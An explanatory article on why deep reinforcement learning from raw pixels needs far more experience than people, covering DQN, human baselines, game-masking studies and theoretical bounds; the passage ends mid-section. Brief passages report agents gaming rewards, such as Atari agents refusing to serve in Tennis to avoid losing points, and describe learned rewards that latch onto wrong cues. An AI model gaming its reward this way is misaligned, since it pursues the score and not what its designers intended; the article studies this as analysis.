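# Learning from Raw Pixels in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Why It Is Slow and Why It Can Miss What People Care About

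## What it means to learn from pixels, and what the argument claims

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot simulation, and receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network with many layers, which lets the agent work from inputs as large as images. The field grew quickly after DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a network that learned to play video games from screen images.

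A pixel-based agent receives only screen images and a reward, and it learns to interpret the images and to act at the same time. Nobody programs in the fact that the screen shows a ball, or that balls bounce. Critics say that this kind of learning is slow, and that the features the agent learns to detect may not match anything a person would point to. To judge either complaint, we need a fairly exact idea of what the agent does with the image.

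### The loop and the update

At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given states. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

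The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point received a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point received now. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Q-learning, an algorithm older than the deep networks, does this by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one estimate:

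$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the agent values "move left" in the present state at 2.0, moves left, scores 1 point, and arrives in a state where it values the best action at 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this step gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, which is 1.7 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17.

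Most steps in a game earn no points. The agent can learn about those steps only from its estimate one step later, so information about a reward has to spread backwards, update by update, to the early moves that made it possible. Because the estimates are useless at the start, the agent has to act at random some of the time to find out what its actions do.

### From the screen to the joystick

Much of the evidence on pixel-based agents comes from a single test bed, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a program can play dozens of its games through one interface. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours, at 60 frames a second, and the joystick allows 18 actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score from one step to the next.

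The console's working memory holds only 1,024 bits, while one uncompressed screen takes about 235,000. The latent state consists of the few facts that determine what happens next. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, these are roughly the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's velocity and the bricks still standing. A person can read these off the screen at a glance, but the agent has to learn the equivalent of a decoder, a function that recovers the latent state from the image.

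Bellemare and colleagues gave a simple linear learner direct access to the console's memory and were surprised that it did no better than the agents that used the screen. A short description of the state is therefore not automatically useful, because its form also matters. The researchers' other agents relied on hand-designed features, such as a record of which colours appear in each tile of a 16-by-14 grid.

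The deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, did not use the designed features. Its input is a stack of four recent frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network. The first layer slides small filters across the image to detect the same patterns at every position, and later layers combine those patterns into larger ones. The network then outputs an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

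Training changes the network's weights $\theta$ so as to shrink a squared error, which Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, write as

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a';\theta^-) - Q(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right)^2$$

This is the Q-learning correction again. In the example above, the bracket equals 1.7 and the loss is about 1.45. DQN makes two additions to keep training stable. It stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random batches from it, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and would push the weights in the same direction. It also computes the target with $\theta^-$, an older copy of the weights that it refreshes only at intervals, so that the target does not change with every update.

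The images have no labels, so the filters in the first layer learn only from the error in the predicted return, which passes back through the network and adjusts every weight. If a filter comes to respond to the ball, that is because responding to the ball made the return easier to predict. DQN also clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1, which removes the difference between a large prize and a small one.

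"From scratch" is still a slight exaggeration, because the convolutional design builds in some prior knowledge about images. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) point out in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* that it assumes similar patterns appear in different parts of the visual field. It includes no knowledge about balls or ladders.

The results established the field's reputation. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own account for general readers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games, with the same architecture and tuning throughout. In Breakout, it learned to open a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

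### Two yardsticks

An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less interaction with its environment to reach a given score. Computing time is a separate measure. Daley and Amato cut the running time of a standard Atari experiment from 25 hours to 9 on one graphics card, but their agent still played the full 200 million frames.

To compare games whose scores have nothing in common, researchers use the human-normalised score:

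$$\frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1, or 100%, for the human reference player. In the figures from the 2015 work that Daley and Amato reproduce, random play at Breakout earns 1.7 points, a professional games tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalized score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. At Pong the three raw scores are −20.7, 9.3 and 18.9, so DQN's normalized score is 132%.

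The percentage depends a good deal on which human set the reference score. A second set of human scores has been in use for a decade. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) takes it from work by Wang and colleagues, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes the same Breakout score to the DQN team. In this set the human scores 30.5 at Breakout and 14.6 at Pong, which lowers DQN's result at Pong from 132% to 112% even though its play is the same.

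Human baselines can differ greatly, as they do for the submarine game Seaquest. The human in the 2012 Atari paper was a beginner who averaged 156 points, while the professional in the later set scored 42,054.7. The best learning agent of 2012 scored 665, which works out at roughly 1,160% of the beginner's level and 1.4% of the professional's. The comparison is rough because the testing rules also differed, a problem that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found across the field and complained about in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). In this literature, "human-level" always means the level of a particular human under particular rules.

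### The two claims

From here on, a "concept" is a property, object or relation that people can name and use to describe or judge a situation, such as "ball", "key", "above" or "about to fall". The case against learning from raw pixels rests on two claims about concepts, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that learning from pixels is slow. A person who sits down at Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, as Kumaran and Hassabis themselves remark, whereas DQN starts with only the pixels, the controls and the score. It must learn whatever it needs to know about balls from changes in the score, which takes many frames. This claim is about sample efficiency, the amount of experience an algorithm needs to learn, and a better algorithm could in principle make it false.

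The other claim is that the concepts an agent learns need not be the ones people care about. The loss function above contains only rewards and predicted returns, so two networks that assign the same values to every screen have the same loss, whatever their inner layers compute. For example, spectators describe what DQN did in Breakout as digging a tunnel. The network may hold something that corresponds to a tunnel, or it may have thousands of separate associations between brick patterns and good returns, and we can't tell which from the score.

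The claim is only that an agent's features are not guaranteed to match a person's concepts, so the two may still overlap. In Breakout, for example, the ball's position affects the return so much that any strong player must depend on it in some form. Experiments have to determine how much features and concepts overlap in practice.

### Three things that "weakly aligned" can mean

People who say that a pixel-based agent is only weakly aligned with human concepts may have any of three different problems in mind.

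The mismatch may lie in the features. Garnelo and colleagues observe that a novice human quickly notices that the paddle and ball in Pong resemble those in Breakout. They argue that a conventional deep agent cannot recognize this likeness because it learns the statistics of each game's screens without forming a general notion of a paddle. An agent with this defect can still play both games very well.

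The behaviour may also pursue something other than what the designers intended. Before DQN existed, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy in their comparison for the Atari games Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape was to do nothing, because an agent that effectively refuses to play never loses a point. They had to add an option to end games after a set number of frames, since an agent in Tennis could go forever without serving. The fault lies in the reward, which was meant to measure playing well but was higher in these games for not playing. Strange features cannot be the cause, because this policy ignores the screen. Features matter when an agent takes a shortcut, which means relying on something that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about, and then goes wrong when the two no longer coincide.

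The remaining possibility is a misread human preference. Many goals have no score, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgement instead. They showed people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. This worked on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. But a learned reward is a guess about what the person was looking at. Suppose someone prefers clips in which the paddle returns the ball, and the paddle is on the right of the screen in most of them. A reward function based on the paddle's position would then fit the answers about as well as one based on returning the ball. An agent could have a good notion of "ball" and pursue its reward faithfully, and still do something nobody asked for.

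Solving one of these problems may therefore not solve the others. For example, an agent given a human concept of a tennis serve can still avoid serving.

### Who made the argument, and who disputes it

The argument took its present form between 2016 and 2018, as a criticism of DQN and its immediate successors. Garnelo and colleagues argued that deep reinforcement learning was slow, brittle, purely reactive and opaque, and proposed a network that turns pixels into symbols for a second, rule-based stage to act on. They cited a related list of requirements by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, who wanted machines to start, as people do, with some understanding of objects and other agents. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), a group at Berkeley wrote that deep agents remained "woefully inefficient" compared with human players.

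Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, presented a popular version of the argument in two 2018 essays. In the first, *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient, he imagines a friend who invites you to play a board game and tells you the legal moves, but not what they mean or how scoring works. You lose thousands of times before narrowly winning. Kurenkov considers learning from reward alone, which he calls "pure RL", just as absurd.

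The story is more vivid than convincing. It shows that a person would be foolish to learn this way, but a person, unlike a computer, cannot play a million games overnight. Kurenkov answers that the comparison is fair because AI aims to do what only people and animals can do. The comparison seems fair for results, but less obviously so for methods. His sequel, The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning*, recommends agents that carry over experience from related tasks, or that receive the goal or instructions as an input instead of inferring them from reward.

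Others hold that general learning methods will close the gap without such help. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known statement of this view. The Gradient describes its proponents' worry that hard-coded human intuitions may be wrong or may restrict what a model can learn, and notes that speech recognition improved when researchers replaced hand-built stages with a single trained network. Kurenkov replies that prior knowledge need not come as a rigid structure. Later agents have far surpassed DQN's scores, so the critics' claims about it may not hold for its successors.

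The dispute is mostly about speed, though. A general method might learn Breakout from pixels as fast as a person does, as the optimists believe, but if it still learns from reward alone, its loss function will contain no more about balls and tunnels than DQN's did.

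## How much more experience agents need than people

Two early comparisons between people and deep agents used the Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by hopping across ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Once the igloo is finished, the player must get inside before time runs out, without falling into the water or running into a bear. The game takes some planning, and DQN played it poorly.

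*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares how much DQN and DeepMind's professional games tester practised. The tester practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, and went over each frame about eight more times from its replay memory. Its Frostbite score was still less than 10% of the tester's.

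Two improved versions of DQN later reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score. The first had under 3.5% after 2 hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Random play earns about 1.5%, so after two hours the agent had learned almost nothing. The game helps DQN in one respect, by awarding points for every white floe. Without those points, the agent would have to build a whole igloo by accident before it learned that igloos are worth anything.

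Two of the authors then tried Frostbite after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice and the other 6,710 after at most 20, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. These results are anecdotal. Both players knew what they hoped to find, and scores vary a lot between sessions (the first author had scored only 3,510 five minutes earlier).

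Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, collected better data by recruiting 127 people online and giving each of them at least 15 minutes with one unfamiliar game. The instructions listed only the keys, so players had to work out the rest themselves. The researchers compared the players with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. They chose two games in which people beat its final score, Frostbite and Venture, and two in which it outscores people, Amidar and Stargunner.

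People did better than random play within the first minute. In all four games, they passed the scores the agent reached after 46 and 115 hours within a few minutes, and in three of the four they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. The human curves slightly overstate how well people did, since each point is a player's best score so far while the tester's benchmark is an average. But that can't explain a difference between minutes and days.

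The same researchers call the 46-hour and 115-hour comparisons unfair because people start with a working visual system, while the agent has to learn to see. So they also compared how fast people and the agent were improving when their scores were equal. This accounts for what the agent has learned about seeing by then, but people still know things about ice and birds that the agent doesn't.

Tsividis and colleagues tested whether that knowledge matters by having separate groups of 63 to 72 people play Frostbite under different conditions. One group saw the birds, fish, crabs and clams only as blurred shapes. Another read the game's original manual first, and a third watched a competent player for 86 seconds. In their first game, ordinary players averaged 356 points and the blurred group averaged 417, a difference well within chance. The group that read the manual averaged 1,848, and the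 group that watched a player averaged 1,144, a level ordinary players need about five minutes to reach.

The researchers concluded that knowing about birds and fish helps very little, but that general expectations do help: the world consists of objects, objects have stable properties, and trying things out reveals the rules. The manual result fits this conclusion well, but the blurring result supports it only weakly. Water, ice floes and igloos stayed recognisable, and the 95% confidence interval for ordinary players ran from 167 to 545 points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

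### Hiding what people know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, a Berkeley group hid much more. They wrote their own games so that they could change how things looked without changing the rules.

The first experiment used a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. The only reward comes at the end, and nobody told the players what the goal was or which figure they controlled. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played the same game with abstract textures in place of the recognisable pictures, and they averaged about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

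Standard deep agents were too slow to finish either version, so the researchers used an agent with a built-in form of curiosity, a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. This agent needed about 4 million inputs on both versions, more than 1,300 times as many as people needed on the recognisable version. MIT Technology Review converts this to about 37 hours of continuous play. At the human players' input rate, it would be closer to 22 hours.

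The main experiment used a larger game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known to be hard for deep agents. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. A different group of 120 people played each version for up to 30 minutes. The figures below are averages.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
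|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
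| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Screen rotated so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| All the visual knowledge about objects masked at once | about 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

The plain blocks remove semantics, meaning what people can infer about an object from its picture. Nearly everyone in the original game went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. In the original game, people could use the pictures of the key and door to work out how to earn the reward before they had earned anything.

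A plain block still stands out from the background, and people treat anything that stands out as worth visiting. The decoys remove that clue, and the time rises from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. The textured backgrounds hide affordances, the actions an object permits, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. Once players identify one ladder, they can recognize the others because they look the same. When every ladder looks different, players have to discover each one separately. The researchers point out that the more general kinds of knowledge, which mattered most in the game, are also the ones infants acquire first.

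So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who finished reported that they could only memorise the route. If the 20-minute average covers only the people who persisted, it understates how hard the game was.

The agent never played this larger game, which was too hard for any agent the researchers had. On the small game, they masked semantics, objects and affordances one at a time, and none of these changes affected the agent significantly. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many inputs. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional design, which builds in a version of the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Each figure for the agent is an average of five successful training runs, so it excludes any runs that never found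 the princess.

We can use these results to roughly guess how much of the gap comes from visual knowledge. People took about 11 times as long on the larger game when they couldn't use that knowledge, while the agent needed over 1,300 times as many inputs as people on the small one. The games differ, so we can't simply divide one number by the other, but people without their visual knowledge would probably beat this agent by a wide margin. They would still know that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left and that games have goals, and they could remember where they last died.

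Prior knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Pixel-based agents against beginners in 2026

Those agents are old for this field, and later algorithms learn far more from two hours of Atari play. But *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap is still wide for standard methods. A language model wrote simple browser versions of well-known games for the study. Twenty people played eight of these for 100 seconds each and were told only about the controls. The agents received small colour images of the same games and learned with PPO or IMPALA, two widely used algorithms from 2017 and 2018.

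On six of the eight games, at least one algorithm reached the average human score. PPO needed about 1 million steps on a copy of Flappy Bird, and IMPALA needed 81 million on a copy of CoinRun. At 60 steps a second, those would be about 5 hours and 375 hours of play. On the other two games, neither algorithm matched people who had played for less than two minutes. The researchers present these results to illustrate their software and did not tune the agents to each game, so tuning could probably improve the scores.

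The same software would run 81 million steps in about four minutes on a machine with four graphics processors. When a simulator is this fast, needing hundreds of hours of experience may not be a practical problem, but it matters when the experience comes from a real robot or when a person has to watch and judge it.

### Unfamiliar games for people and language models

Researchers can also reduce people's head start by inventing games that nobody has played. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and machines had ten lives in each of ten new games. The median person solved nine of the games, while Double DQN did not solve any levels. We can learn little from that failure, because ten lives are far too few for a network that starts from random weights.

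In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the machines much more time. Their human data came from 32 adults who each learned six games in a brain scanner. The researchers count twelve games, six for each of two groups, but five were common to both, so there are seven distinct games. These include a puzzle with boxes and holes, a chase after fleeing birds, and simplified versions of Zelda and Lemmings. Each game has nine levels, and later levels introduce new rules. People saw only coloured squares with abstract symbols, similar to the Berkeley group's plain blocks.

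The researchers compared these people with eleven AI systems. Two were deep agents, Double DQN and EfficientZero V2, which learns to predict the game and uses its predictions to plan ahead. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third, EMPA, which works out explicit rules and plans with them. The other eight were large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

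To compare learning speeds, the researchers counted the steps that each player took up to its first win on a level, including failed attempts. They pooled these counts over all levels, took logarithms, and measured how far each machine's distribution lay from the human one with the earth mover's distance. We can picture the two distributions as heaps of sand along a line. The distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand times how far it travels. For heaps of equal size on a single line, this is

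$$D = \int |F_{\text{machine}}(x) - F_{\text{human}}(x)|\,dx$$

Here $x$ is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and $F(x)$ is the share of first wins that came within that many steps. If a machine needed exactly ten times as many steps as people on every level, its distribution would be the human one shifted right by ln 10, so $D$ would be about 2.3.

| Player | What it received | Distance from people | Levels solved |
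|---|---|---|---|
| People | Coloured squares on a screen | – | 75% |
| Double DQN | Grids marking where each type of object is | 3.07 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | The same grids, and three easier warm-up levels for each game | 3.22 | see below |
| EMPA | A hand-written vocabulary of possible rules, and a simulator | 0.49 | 64% |
| Eight reasoning models | Text listing colours and positions, and general hints about such games | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% |

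DeepSeek V4-Pro was the reasoning model closest to people, at a distance of 0.28. With natural logarithms, which fit the step counts in the paper, that distance corresponds to a typical factor of about 1.3, and a distance of 3.07 corresponds to a factor of about 21.

The distance covers only the levels a machine eventually won, and it would also be large for a machine that learned much faster than people. It therefore measures similarity to people more than skill. DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most levels, 65%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro solved at most 55%.

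The shares depend on how levels are counted. A supplementary table in the same paper gives 87% for DeepSeek V3.2, 80% for EfficientZero V2, 54% for EMPA and 47% for Double DQN. These shares differ from those in the text, probably because the table leaves out levels that a machine never reached. The text gives no overall share for EfficientZero V2 on the stricter count.

People also made better use of a first win. Their later wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. Some of the models replayed their first winning route move by move, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

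Poorly built baselines can exaggerate a gap like this one. The Double DQN code from an earlier study of the same participants had seven errors, one of which limited its random exploration to two of the six actions. Botos and colleagues corrected these errors and tried 256 configurations for each game, so coding errors or poor tuning are unlikely to explain Double DQN's result.

None of the machines learned from pixels, however. The researchers replaced the screen images with object grids to separate learning the rules from learning to see, and the reasoning models read text. The study therefore doesn't measure how much more experience agents need when they must also learn to see. But Double DQN was slow even with the objects already picked out for it, so learning to see cannot be the only reason deep agents need so much experience.

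### Is it a fair race?

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of related problems while DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and answered that they were making the same point. They argued that people learn quickly because they never start from scratch, so machines should not have to either.

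The size of people's head start depends on when we start counting their experience. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, over a hundred times as long as DQN trained on Frostbite. But DQN trained for 924 hours on each of 49 games, about 45,000 hours in all, and carried nothing over from one game to the next. Some advocates of deep learning would also count evolution in the human total, as a very long period of training before birth.

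EfficientZero V2 shows how much the comparison depends on when counting starts. Its distance of 3.22 includes the steps it spent on the warm-up levels. The supplementary table, which seems to leave those steps out, gives it a median of 173 steps to a first win, averaged over the games, against 73 for people. When its warm-up isn't counted, the agent looks fairly close to people, whose own warm-up is never counted.

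So the raw ratio of hours overstates how much worse the agent's learning algorithm is. It is still a fair guide to how long we would have to wait for an untrained agent to become useful at a new task. Prior knowledge also may not explain the whole gap between people and agents.

As the objection implies, machines also do better with prior knowledge and worse when that knowledge misleads them. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a model pretrained on images and text chooses which past experiences an agent should study again. The researchers changed the pictures this model saw, for example by drawing keys as lava, but not what the agent saw. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often, much as people did when the Berkeley group swapped the pictures in its game.

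In 2016, Lake and colleagues doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would be enough for them to learn new ones as people do. Current language models are some evidence against that doubt, at least when somebody describes the game to them in words. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on 20 new text games with hidden rules, some deliberately perverse, such as one where you earn a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch. On a normalised scale, the best person's peak score was 84.3, the five best people averaged 75.1, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, peaked at 80.1. Averaged over all attempts, the model scored 61.0 and the best person 53.5.

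Knowledge alone doesn't produce these results, though. Botos and colleagues also tested their reasoning models with reasoning switched off, so the models received only their past observations and actions. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of the levels with reasoning and 18% without it. Its training was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it used its experience during the game.

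## Why learning to see from reward costs so many samples

Double DQN learned slowly even when it was given ready-made objects. This showed that learning to see accounts for only part of the experience deep agents need, though that part can still be large.

In Pong, DQN's input is four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. What happens next depends on roughly six numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the height of each paddle. The agent has to learn to compute these six, or something equivalent, from the pixels. It learns only from a reward of −1 when it misses the ball, 1 when its opponent does, and 0 the rest of the time.

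A rough estimate shows how little information the reward provides. Suppose a beginner loses a point on one decision in fifty and receives a reward of zero on the rest. Each reward then carries about 0.14 bits on average. Over 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, this adds up to about 14,000 bits, which is less than two kilobytes, while a single downscaled greyscale frame takes up about seven kilobytes.

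*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) lists the Pong scores that several agents reached with this much experience. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, scored −20.6, about the same as random play. A version of Rainbow that trains more heavily on the same amount of play reached 1.3. SimPLe, which learns to predict the game and uses its predictions for extra practice, reached 12.8, not far below the human score of 14.6. Two hours of Pong evidently contain enough information to play it well, but standard Rainbow learned almost nothing from them.

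### How poor features and poor data sustain each other

Most of DQN's early updates train the network toward arbitrary numbers. Its first value estimates are arbitrary, and on a step without reward, the target is just the estimate for the next screen multiplied by the discount factor, 0.99. If that estimate happens to be 0.03, training adjusts every filter in the network to bring the current estimate closer to 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297, a number unrelated to Pong.

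Only a won or lost point adds information to DQN's targets beyond the network's own predictions. DQN makes those predictions with an older copy of its weights, so the effect of a lost point spreads back by only about one decision each time DQN refreshes the copy, except where the network already treats earlier and later screens alike. Later agents speed this up by summing the rewards of several steps. The Atari agent that Srinivas and colleagues trained uses 20.

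Information about reward can also be lost as it passes back from later screens to earlier ones. Two screens might differ only in whether the paddle is in line with the ball. In one, the agent is about to return the ball, which is worth 0, and in the other it is about to miss, which is worth −1. If the network's filters don't yet detect a gap of a few pixels, it gives both screens the same estimate. When the two are equally common, the estimate with the smallest squared error is −0.5. The screen before them then gets a target of about −0.5 whichever way the agent moved, so the target contains no information about which move was better.

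Poor features also limit the data an agent collects. An agent that cannot locate the ball rarely returns it, so its replay memory fills with short rallies that all end the same way. It sees few fast or steeply angled returns and has little chance to learn features for them. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*. An agent needs an accurate decoder to explore, but it also needs to explore to learn an accurate decoder, so errors in one can compound errors in the other.

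The network's design can add to the instability. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, studied soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots. Its critic estimates returns and its actor chooses actions, and both use the same image filters. When the actor's training signal changed the filters, it also changed the critic's estimates, which were supposed to guide the actor. Results improved considerably when the researchers trained the filters only on the critic's errors. Over 90% of the agent's weights were in the part that processes images, so most of the network depended on a scarce and shifting training signal.

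### What the theory guarantees

The standard mathematical model of this problem is the Block Markov decision process, or Block MDP. An episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the environment is in a latent state $s_h$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$, and it produces an image $x_h$ by drawing from an emission distribution $\psi$ that depends on the state. The agent sees only the image and chooses an action $a_h$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$:

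$$x_h \sim \psi(\cdot \mid s_h), \qquad r_h \sim R(s_h,a_h), \qquad s_{h+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h,a_h)$$

One state can produce many images. For example, the same positions of ball and paddles can appear under different score displays. But no image can come from two different states:

$$\operatorname{supp}\psi(\cdot \mid s) \cap \operatorname{supp}\psi(\cdot \mid s') = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } s \neq s'$$

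The support, supp, is the set of images a state can produce. Each state has its own block of images, which gives the model its name, so there is a perfect decoder $\phi^\star$ with $\phi^\star(x_h) = s_h$. The agent isn't given this decoder, but it starts with a set $\Phi$ of candidates that includes it. In practice, $\Phi$ might be all the functions that a given network architecture can compute.

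It helps to know first what learning costs an agent that sees the latent state directly. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return as

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the horizon takes eight times as many. No algorithm can improve on this rate across all environments of a given size.

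For an agent that sees only images, earlier work that Amortila and colleagues summarise gives a bound of the form

$$\text{poly}\left(|\mathcal{S}|,\ |\mathcal{A}|,\ H,\ 1/\varepsilon,\ \log|\Phi|\right)$$

"Poly" means that the number of episodes grows no faster than some fixed power of these quantities. The bound does not depend on the number of possible images. The difficulty of learning to see enters through the term $\log|\Phi|$, which theorists also use to measure how many labelled examples ordinary supervised learning would need to learn the decoder. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each can take up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 22 million. In principle, an agent can therefore learn to see from reward without needing exponentially many episodes.

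Six numbers can describe the state of Pong, but if each can take 100 values, there are $10^{12}$ latent states, and the bound grows with the number of states. With that many states, even the guarantee for an agent that sees the true state is useless. Practical agents do much better than these bounds suggest because similar states usually call for similar actions, which a bound based only on the number of states doesn't account for.

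The bounds also apply only to the number of episodes, not to computation. A learner might need little data but an infeasible amount of computation to use it. If it tests every candidate decoder against its data, the data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the number of tests grows with the number itself. For a million candidates, the logarithm is about 14, but the learner has to run a million tests. With $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ candidates, the search would never finish. Real agents use gradient descent instead, which is fast but isn't guaranteed to use the data as well as an exhaustive search would. So when an agent needs many frames in an experiment, we can't tell from the count alone whether the problem required them or the training method wasted them.

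### When one image is not enough

A single frame of Pong doesn't show the ball's direction, so the Block MDP doesn't strictly apply when each observation is one frame. A more general model covers $L$-step decodable environments, in which the latest $L$ observations and actions together determine the state.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Efroni and colleagues that an agent without access to the latent state can need on the order of $A^L$ samples in the worst case, where $A$ is the number of actions. With six actions and $L = 10$, that is $6^{10}$, or about 60 million samples, ignoring constant factors.

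The worst case is like a combination lock with ten digits and six choices for each. The screen stays blank until the last digit, and only the right combination earns a reward. The last ten actions determine the state of the lock, so the lock is 10-step decodable. But an agent that doesn't know the combination can only guess, and each failure rules out just one of the 60 million possibilities. If the agent could see after every digit whether the combination was still correct, it would need at most about 60 attempts.

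Song and colleagues also report a general result of this kind, which Cai and colleagues proved in 2024. If the agent can see the latent states during training, it can learn a good policy with data and computing time that are polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, steps and possible observations. The dependence on observations is a serious limitation for images, because an 84-by-84 frame with 256 shades of grey can take $256^{7{,}056}$ forms.

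The $A^L$ bound doesn't explain DQN's slow start at Pong. If one observation is enough to determine the state, then $L = 1$ and $6^1$ is 6. Even with a stack of four frames, $6^4$ is only 1,296. The number of samples needed grows exponentially when the agent must act for a long time without visible signs of progress, and adding pixels to the image does not increase that number. Pong is also far from the worst case, because every new frame shows where the ball is.

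### Known rules and unreadable pictures

Because counting states gives useless bounds for a game like Pong, theorists look for other kinds of structure that make learning easy. Amortila and colleagues found that, for most of the well-studied kinds, a problem that is easy for an agent that sees the latent state can be hard for one that sees only images, even if the second agent knows the rules of the latent environment completely.

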